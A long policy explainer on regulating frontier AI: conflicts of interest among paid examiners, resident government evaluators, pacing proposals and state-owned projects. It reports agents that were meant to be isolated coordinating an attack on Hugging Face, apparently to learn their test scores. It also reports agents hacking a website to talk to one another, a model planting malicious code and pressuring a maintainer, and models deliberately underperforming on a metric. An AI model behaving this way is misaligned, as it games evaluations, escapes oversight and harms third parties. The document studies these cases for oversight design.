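Nguyen and colleagues compare the problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that bundled home loans into bonds chose a rating agency and paid it to say how safe the bonds were. The federal commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Of the securities given that rating in 2006, 83% later lost it.

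The agencies also had poor data and misjudged the housing market, so the crisis does not prove that fees made them lenient. An earlier episode gives better evidence. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

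An AI examiner might face even more pressure. Moody's had many clients, but Ashby might have one or two, and losing Larkfield could put it out of business.

**Liability.** One remedy is to let victims sue a careless examiner. Ashby would then have to weigh Larkfield's fees against the cost of a disaster it should have predicted. The July bill would instead make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if it was grossly careless, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

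Without immunity, Ashby could owe $200 billion while earning $30 million a year, and no sensible person would start the firm and no insurer would cover it. But Congress could choose something between full liability and almost none, such as making a negligent examiner repay several years of fees. Lawsuits would still come late. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion over its mortgage ratings in 2015, seven years after the financial crisis.

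The July bill relies mainly on the threat that Ashby will lose its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if Ashby loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. Ashby can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it found the problem, recommended an adequate fix and was ignored, which gives it a good reason to record the problems it finds.

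Revocation works well when mistakes show up often. Catastrophes are rare, so a useless examiner may look excellent for years. If Heron and its successors had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. Waiting for disasters is therefore a poor way to find bad examiners, and the government has to repeat some of the examiners' tests. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments for this purpose. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on whether IVOs remain independent.

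The threat is also weaker if there are few examiners. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, large American companies had only four big accounting firms to choose from. If only Ashby and one competitor could examine a frontier developer, the Under Secretary might hesitate to close either.

**Random assignment.** The government could instead assign examiners to companies at random. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories had normally chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements.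 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

This is stronger evidence than an analogy with banks, because changing the auditors' incentives changed what they reported. The experiment combined several reforms, though, so random assignment may explain only part of the change. Also, anyone with the right equipment can repeat a smoke measurement, while two competent teams may disagree about whether Heron could deceive its developer. Ashby might need months to learn how Larkfield's systems work, so the government would have to assign it for several years at a time. Assignment would also remove much of the competition that supporters of regulatory markets want.

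In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate certain bonds. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never put such a system in place. The July FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its examiner.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide oversight into three functions and fund them differently. Neutral sources, excluding AI companies, would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested." The companies would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organization with experience of classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

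Under this plan, Larkfield could help pay for the instruments without influencing the passing score. Nguyen and colleagues would also have companies commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that Larkfield could not punish a harsh report by cutting off either. The researchers would train evaluators for a lasting career and set rules on conflicts of interest, so that examiners are not seeking jobs at the companies they examine.

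They are cautious about what any of these examiners could certify today. Because models change so quickly, they would have examiners approve a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than one version of Heron, and label early findings as provisional. That makes certification more honest but less useful to an official who has to decide whether Heron may go on sale tomorrow.

The plan does not settle who would pay evaluators in the long run. If AI companies do, evaluators would again face some pressure from them. RAND already gets most of its money from the federal government, and if the government also paid for the evaluations, officials could pressure the evaluators instead. A private evaluator that the government chose and funded would also differ little from a government one.

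## Government evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development

A government could also station examiners, called resident evaluators, inside AI companies and give them continuing access to the companies' people, records and models. Supporters want evaluators there because a model can do serious harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Several of these supporters would also limit how fast AI capabilities may grow, and officials would need to see companies' research to enforce such a limit.

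### Accidents before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

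A law that applies only at release does not cover tests done before release. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the AI Kill Switch Act to this incident. The bill would cover such tests, but only if officials knew about them.

A government may not find out about an AI incident for months. In May, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. Reuters revealed this on September 4 and reported that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). There were apparently two delays, one before OpenAI officials knew and another before the public did. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours shortens only the second, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A resident evaluator would also shorten the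 second delay, and might shorten the first by spotting an incident the company had missed.

Government staff also have accidents. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Resident evaluators who ran their own tests would need to follow the same containment rules as the company.

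### How resident bank examiners work

For decades, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has kept teams of examiners on site at the largest ones all year. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They read internal risk reports, meet managers regularly and choose a few areas to study in depth, such as credit card lending or computer security.

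The regulator rates each bank from 1 (best) to 5, judging its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings. The bank must keep the rating secret. When examiners find a weakness, they usually begin by warning the bank privately, in writing, about what it has to fix. If the bank does too little, the regulator can issue formal orders and fines. Examiners can act on poor management before the bank has broken any law or lost any money.

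Much of this could carry over to AI. An evaluator who had spent a year at Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would know which teams rush their tests and which engineers to ask about Heron, the company's new model. Federal law also lets a bank show examiners documents covered by attorney-client privilege without losing the privilege against anyone else. If Congress gave AI companies the same assurance, Larkfield would have less reason to withhold an embarrassing memo from evaluators.

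Examiners can still miss a great deal. In 2012, about 65 OCC examiners were working on site at JPMorgan Chase while traders in one of its offices lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had omitted the office's results from routine reports and that the examiners did not notice. The bank had also adopted a new formula that roughly halved the measured risk of the trades. Larkfield could similarly mislead its evaluators by leaving some agents' records out of a weekly report or changing how it scores a safety test. The evaluators would therefore need to search the company's systems themselves.

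At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors had withdrawn $42 billion in a single day. An AI evaluator who found Heron attacking another company's computers would need a way to reach, within hours, an official with the power to stop it.

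AI examiners would also lack some of the tools that bank examiners rely on. Bank examiners can measure a bank's capital in money and compare it with a required minimum, but there is no comparable unit for Heron's tendency to deceive its developer. The volume of records is another obstacle. If 1,200 agents each wrote 5,000 words an hour, they would produce 6 million words an hour. A person reads about 15,000 words an hour, so keeping up would take 400 people. The evaluators would have to rely on software, and probably on other AI models, to choose what they read.

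The program would be affordable because there are few companies. Thirty evaluators at each of six companies would be 180 people. If each cost $400,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but not for the AI industry, the program would cost $72 million a year. That is almost five times CAISI's yearly budget, but a tiny fraction of what the companies spend. Finding and hiring 180 people with the right skills might be harder than funding the program.

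### The SAFE AI Act

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy have drafted a bill that would put such evaluators in place. They published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, 2026, and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and points to models that broke out of tests and hacked other companies. Maloy makes the more modest argument that companies should show they have done due diligence before their systems go into wide use.

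Hashim and colleagues explain that government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, whereas the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would use private examiners. Larkfield could not let its engineers use Heron for three months and have it tested only just before the launch. The government would also write the safety standards for models, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

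One government would then write the standard, run the test and decide on the result. That avoids the conflict of interest that arises when an examiner depends on the company's fees. But if the government's test were poor, the law would not guarantee that a second examiner tested Heron with different methods. Congress could reduce this risk by letting companies submit competing evidence and giving them a quick appeal. The sponsors promise "due process" in their outline.

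The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Heron broke into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital could sue Larkfield. Existing law offers a less certain route. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If Larkfield were liable for whatever Heron did on its own, the hospital would not have to argue about what Larkfield should have foreseen. The case would be harder if a criminal told Heron to rob a bank, because the criminal intended the robbery.

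The boldest clauses would let CAISI require a company to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The easiest input to count is computing power. If the limit were a threefold increase per year, Larkfield could go from Heron's 2 × 10^27 operations to 6 × 10^27 for a model a year later. But if its researchers had also found a way to get the same results from half the computing power, the new run would be equivalent to one with six times Heron's computing power. A limit on capabilities themselves would account for such efficiency gains, but someone would have to measure capabilities on a single scale.

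CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research, in which models design and build their successors without people. The word "meaningful" would need a definition. Suppose Larkfield assigned one engineer to approve every change that Heron proposed to the next model. If Heron proposed 480 changes in an eight-hour day, the engineer would have one minute for each and would understand very little of what they approved. A workable rule might limit how many changes each person may approve, or require people to choose the goals of each experiment and be able to explain its results.

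The bill would let states pass stronger laws. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, and federal rules often take more than a year. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one. Maloy is so far its only Republican backer.

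### Proposals to slow down

The idea of limiting the pace of AI reached Congress from inside the industry. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. The tools would need to exist before anyone could decide to use them.

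In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He expected progress to "still seem fast" under such a policy. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably.

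In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

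The wait applies to one use of a model. In principle, Larkfield could sell Heron to hospitals and banks during those weeks if Heron had passed its other checks, while its own researchers had to keep working with the previous model. This delay affects the public much less than the 30-day hold on release in an earlier example, because customers do not have to wait. It also gives evaluators time to see how Heron behaves before it can influence its successor. A flaw in Heron, such as a habit of cheating on tests, could carry over to a model that Heron helped train.

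A fixed wait also slows research more as research gets faster. If Larkfield needs 270 days to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to at most 360 days, cutting the pace by up to a quarter. If AI shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait could lengthen the cycle to 120 days, cutting the pace by up to three-quarters. Larkfield could never complete much more than four generations a year, however good its models became at research. The wait would therefore slow development only a little in ordinary times but much more during a runaway acceleration, when its supporters most want it to.

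The rule depends on the meaning of "much stronger." If a model counted as much stronger when it was 1.5 times as capable as the one before, Larkfield could build two models in a row, each 1.4 times as capable as the last, without triggering the wait. The second would be 1.96 times as capable as the starting point. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one its evaluators had cleared for research, but it would still need a way to measure capability numerically.

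On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would then move. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

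In Amodei's plan, Larkfield can continue after a fixed number of days, while under OpenAI's limits it must first show that it is ready. OpenAI's approach is stricter if the safeguards prove hard to build, because a company might be stuck at one limit for years. It is also more open to dispute, since somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Companies that judged each other would have a reason to be lenient, so that others would be lenient with them. Rivals that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law, which is a practical argument for having a government set the limits. A purely American limit would not cover developers in other countries, a problem that an international agency might address.

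### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by their perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and, before seeing each piece, assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n pieces that actually came, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

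Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the words in "the patient needs rest," with each word counted as one piece. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

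Perplexity has two advantages for a regulator. Testers can compute it with little computing power on any text, including text that no company has seen. It also tends to fall steadily as companies train larger models on more data, so an agency could set a limit before knowing which new skills models would gain below it. For example, the agency might bar a company from training a model with a perplexity under a certain figure on a secret set of documents until the company has shown that its safeguards work.

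Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections.

Kaplan argues that perplexity does not capture much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows pre-training, can make Heron far better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting the next word. Larkfield can also give Heron more time to work, better tools or a thousand copies of itself to work with, none of which changes its perplexity.

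He also considers the measure easy to game. Larkfield might deliberately train Heron to predict the test documents a little worse without weakening its other abilities. Even an honest company's figure depends on how its software divides text into pieces. In the example above, the model gave the whole phrase a probability of 1/256. If its software had split the phrase into two pieces instead of four, the perplexity would have been the square root of 256, or 16, even though the model predicted the phrase equally well. An agency could fix that problem by averaging over letters instead of pieces. Deliberate underperformance would be harder to detect, and resident evaluators with access to the training records would be more likely than outsiders to find it.

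Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can improve models without hitting the limit. That could make matters worse, because a model trained on rewards may learn to pursue the score instead of the task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been after information about their score.

The phrase "exceed human ability" is also a problem. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and McLean, 2022) found that people were worse than even quite small models of the time at guessing the next piece of a text. On this measure, AI passed humans years before it could do most jobs. An agency could still use a limit based on perplexity to compare one model with another, but would learn little from it about how far either was ahead of people.

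Kaplan's objections are sound, even though his company competes with OpenAI and favors its own plan. They are also a problem for Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act, since both require a way to measure how much stronger one model is than another. A combination of several measures would be harder to game than any one of them, though companies and officials would then argue about how to weight them.

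### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. The suspicion is that leading companies ask for rules because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't.

Critics who want more regulation are also suspicious of Amodei's call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. He does not want the industry to police its own pace.

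Anthropic's conduct in Washington gives the critics some support. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make blocking the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. A month later, Amodei endorsed a government power to block risky training. The change could reflect the criticism or a growing fear of the technology, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

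Whether a mandatory wait would protect the leading companies depends on how Congress wrote it. If every company had to wait 90 days when it reached a given level, they would all lose the same time and stay in the same order, which would suit whoever is ahead. If only the company with the strongest model had to wait, a rival three months behind could catch up, so a leader proposing that rule would be acting against its own interest. Congress could spare small companies the costs of evaluators and paperwork by exempting those far from the frontier, as the main bills largely do. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details, but it does not show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

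### What a doubling every 3.6 months implies

METR's estimates of models' time horizons give a rough sense of how much a delay matters. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

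If that rate continues, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table applies this formula to the delays in the pacing plans and the SAFE AI Act, starting from a horizon of 27 hours.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.55 | about 1.5 times | about 39 hours |
| 90 days | 0.82 | about 1.8 times | about 48 hours |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 864 hours |

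The wait in Amodei's plan is therefore a little shorter than one doubling time. It would give evaluators two or three months with a model before its successor began to benefit from it, though it would not change the race much. Models would improve far more during the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act. If Congress passed the bill today and the trend held, its standards would first apply to models that could complete, half the time, a task that takes a skilled person 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Until then, the government would have to rely on the emergency power, without resident evaluators who could tell it when to use that power. Congress could narrow the gap by sending evaluators in at once to observe and report, while giving the agency longer to write binding standards.

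The 18-month projection is sensitive to the doubling time. Growth would be 12-fold if the doubling time were 5 months instead of 3.6, and 64-fold if it were 3 months. METR also finds that its measurements get harder to make as models improve, because they require devising tasks that take people days or weeks and then finding people to do them.

A longer horizon also does not translate directly into danger. METR's estimate comes mainly from software tasks with answers that a tester can check, so it provides little evidence of whether Heron could help someone make a biological weapon, persuade an official to break the rules or choose a promising line of research. It measures what a model can do when it tries, while the attack on Hugging Face raised the separate question of what a model will try to do. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can try a hundred times but not for a hospital,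 so a model with a given horizon could be useful for hacking long before it is reliable enough for medical use.

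## Governments that build or own advanced AI themselves

A government that owned Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could slow it down by telling its managers to wait, without needing a new law. Ownership gives officials more direct control over a frontier model than a license or a resident evaluator does, but supporters disagree about how to use that control. Some want the state to make AI safer or to share its profits. Others want the United States to build the most powerful AI before China does, and would spend public money to speed up the work. A government could run one national project, take shares in private companies, build models with allies and industry, or join a multinational laboratory.

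### A Manhattan Project for AI

Most plans for a national project aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as people at all intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence."

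Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to decide wars, so he wants it under a military chain of command rather than a company's chief executive. He also thinks only the government can keep the model weights from Chinese spies. He imagines a joint venture in which AI developers and cloud providers work for the state much as defense contractors do, and he does not expect officials to seize the companies. According to the profile *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he calls himself a "big believer in the American private sector." He trusts the state with this much power partly because American checks and balances have lasted more than 200 years.

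In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. It wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. Leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The government would fund the companies but not own them. Unless the contracts included safety conditions, officials would have less control over Larkfield than a licensing agency would.

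The cost would not rule out a government project to build advanced AI. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took 0.4% of American GDP, which would now be about $100 billion a year, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department's laboratories use their data and supercomputers to train AI for science. In his order, he compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but he left the development of frontier AI to private companies.

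### Shares and vetoes

Buying the existing AI companies would cost a government far more than starting its own project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers full nationalization very unlikely because the government would have to pay trillions of dollars or seize the companies from owners who would fight it in court.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would give the government shares without buying them, through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes a 5% yearly dividend, which comes to a little over $1,000 for each American. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate,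 would vote the shares. Half the votes are normally enough to block a proposal but not to pass one, so the commission could stop some of Larkfield's plans more easily than it could impose its own. The bill had no cosponsors when Fortune (2026) asked Sanders about it.

Trump prefers voluntary stakes. On June 5 he said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, by the Cato Institute's count. OpenAI then discussed giving the government a 5% stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same. The talks were very preliminary when they became public on July 2, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted that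 none of the other companies had indicated they would take part.

OpenAI presents the stake as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. But the news came while the government was still deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 to everyone, and a shareholder has a financial interest in that decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that Larkfield is worth $500 billion and that blocking Heron would destroy a fifth of its value. The block would cost a government with a 5% stake $5 billion, and one with a 50% stake $50 billion. The larger stake would carry enough votes to influence the company, while the smaller one would give the government a reason to go easy on Larkfield but almost no power over it as an owner.

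A "golden share" reverses this by giving the government a veto over certain decisions without necessarily giving it any of the profits. U.S. Steel granted one to win approval for its merger with a Japanese company, and the government can use it to veto plant closures, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A golden share in Larkfield could let officials veto the publication of Heron's weights. It would steer the company better than a small ordinary stake, although officials who demanded one in exchange for some other approval would be regulating by bargaining.

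*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), by the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, supports the senator's goals but rejects his method. They argue that a government with shares in AI companies would want to weaken regulation and suppress competition to raise the value of its shares. They cite Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has inhibited climate policy. But Norway has also taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil platforms since 1991, so the example is not clear-cut.

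They would tax AI companies and separately fund an "AI Public Option," models that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones. Swiss university researchers trained one such model, Apertus, on public supercomputers. It is far more transparent than the leading commercial models but does not seriously compete with them in performance. A public model could give hospitals and schools another choice and show that openness is practical, but it would not stop Larkfield from training a dangerous model. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), a later piece on Schneier's blog, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. Buying them would be cheaper then, but the public would have had no say while the companies were strongest.

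### A partnership of allies

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies build frontier models together, partly because of the cost. A training run of 10^29 operations, fifty times as large as Heron's, might need tens of millions of chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars. Another reason is that the United States depends on its allies for chips. A Dutch company makes essential chipmaking machines, and a Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips.

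The proposed partnership would follow the example of the F-35 fighter jet program, which the United States leads while allies contribute money and get different levels of access. That program is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. The partners would order a future generation of chips in advance, build a data center and train one frontier model under strict security, with outside testing throughout. If that worked, they would build a larger one. Eventually the remaining private and national projects might join, and for a time chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership. Users in member countries could access the model online, or a licensed organization in each country could get a protected copy to adapt.

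Belfield ranks this plan against a purely private and a purely national project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to worsen a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are one researcher's judgments, and several depend on the allies having real influence. Yet Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies free to object or leave. Allies would have the most leverage at the start, when they could withhold money and machines. Once the trained model was in an American data center, a country that left could withhold future contributions but could not take the model back. One possible technical remedy, which Belfield mentions in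 another context, is chips that start a training run only after every partner has approved it with a cryptographic key. Allies could then block the training of a new model, but they still could not control how the US government used an existing one.

### A CERN for AI

Supporters of a multinational laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI," after the physics laboratory that European countries founded in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the comparison for a plan to put €20 billion into giant AI data centers. The centers would supply computing power to companies and researchers, so Europe would be helping others build frontier models more than controlling how they build them.

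In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter plan, a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. This would end the race if every country able to compete joined and obeyed. Enforcing the ban would require international inspections and control over chips, and a country that cheated could gain a huge advantage. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because AI, unlike particle physics, has great military value and members could steal what they helped to build.

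Supporters reply that the alternative may be worse. *AGI and World Government*, by the research group Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if progress then accelerated enough. If so, the project's voting rules would be something like a constitution for everyone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out such rules in a draft treaty. Intelsat, an international satellite network founded in 1964, is a precedent for a joint project among countries with very unequal power. The American member began with 61% of the votes, and its share fell as other members used the network more. The United States might accept similar terms for AI, but countries outside its alliance would have much less reason to.

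### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the main arguments for merging Western efforts, whether under one government or several.

**Fewer racers.** A single project has no Western rival to beat, so it could spend longer on testing. It would also take fewer gambles. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of building a disastrous model. The chance that at least one of them does so is

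1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23, or 23%.

A single project with a 5% risk would be safer than five companies that each carry that risk, but by less than if the companies' failures were independent. Because companies share methods and staff, the combined risk for five would lie somewhere between 5% and 23%, the figure for independent failures. The merged project's risk might also exceed 5%, because it would have no rivals looking for flaws in its models or competing with it to seem responsible. Forethought adds that regulation could temper the race among companies without merging them.

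Pooling all Western chips might give the project a long enough lead over China that it could pause later, at the most dangerous stage, without falling behind. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by pooling its own chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. Forethought is unsure whether the race would become more or less intense.

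A single project could improve security because it has fewer systems to defend and can use the government's best protection, but it is also a more attractive target. The Manhattan Project had wartime secrecy and military guards, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design. A single project would probably do more to keep model weights from criminals than from a determined great power. The government could also require high security at several companies, which would bring part of the benefit without merging them.

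Forethought considers concentration of power the strongest argument against a single project. Competing companies have to sell their best models, which spreads capability through society, while a project without rivals could keep its best models for itself and the officials who run it. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if someone had tampered with a model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and that AI could replace many of them. The danger grows if AI systems obey one leader, if someone has secretly trained them to serve that person, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones. A national project could, by design, make its systems obey one leader and limit access to a few people, and it could also make secret training harder to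 detect.

The designers of a centralized project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and could bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts such rules would last, because a powerful monopoly can drop a policy, while a company facing competition must sell its products to survive. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralization would probably do more harm than good.

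*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest essay for the AI Futures Project, ranks the options differently. Marsh's first choice is an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, followed by a US government-backed effort without such an agreement, and then a race led by companies with little oversight. Marsh agrees that the government-backed effort would concentrate power but thinks the United States remains fairly resistant to coups, and sees much of the danger in company leaders acting secretly. The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because Forethought compares one project with several that the government regulates reasonably well, while Marsh compares a government-led effort with companies left mostly to themselves. The case for a national project is much weaker if licensing or resident evaluators work.

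### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted and regulated nuclear power, and also built dangerous technology itself. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and bomb factories. In 1954 Congress let private companies run reactors under AEC licenses, and in 1974 it split the agency.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) often put its programs ahead of safety. In 1953, thousands of sheep died after grazing downwind of its nuclear tests in Nevada. The commission publicly denied that fallout was to blame, although government veterinarians who had examined the animals suspected radiation. A study it commissioned in the mid-1960s found that the worst reactor accident could kill far more people than the 3,400 estimated earlier. The commission did not publish the study, which the public saw only in 1973. When the AEC held hearings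 in 1972 on whether emergency cooling systems would work, some of its own researchers testified about doubts that their superiors had discouraged them from raising. The division that funded much of the safety research was also developing a new type of reactor, and the two efforts competed for money.

Outside supervision did not correct this for many years. Congress had given the job to a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members had access to secrets and became some of nuclear power's strongest promoters. Marsh proposes a joint committee on AGI for similar reasons of expertise and secrecy, but would limit it to two years, which might give its members less time to start promoting the industry.

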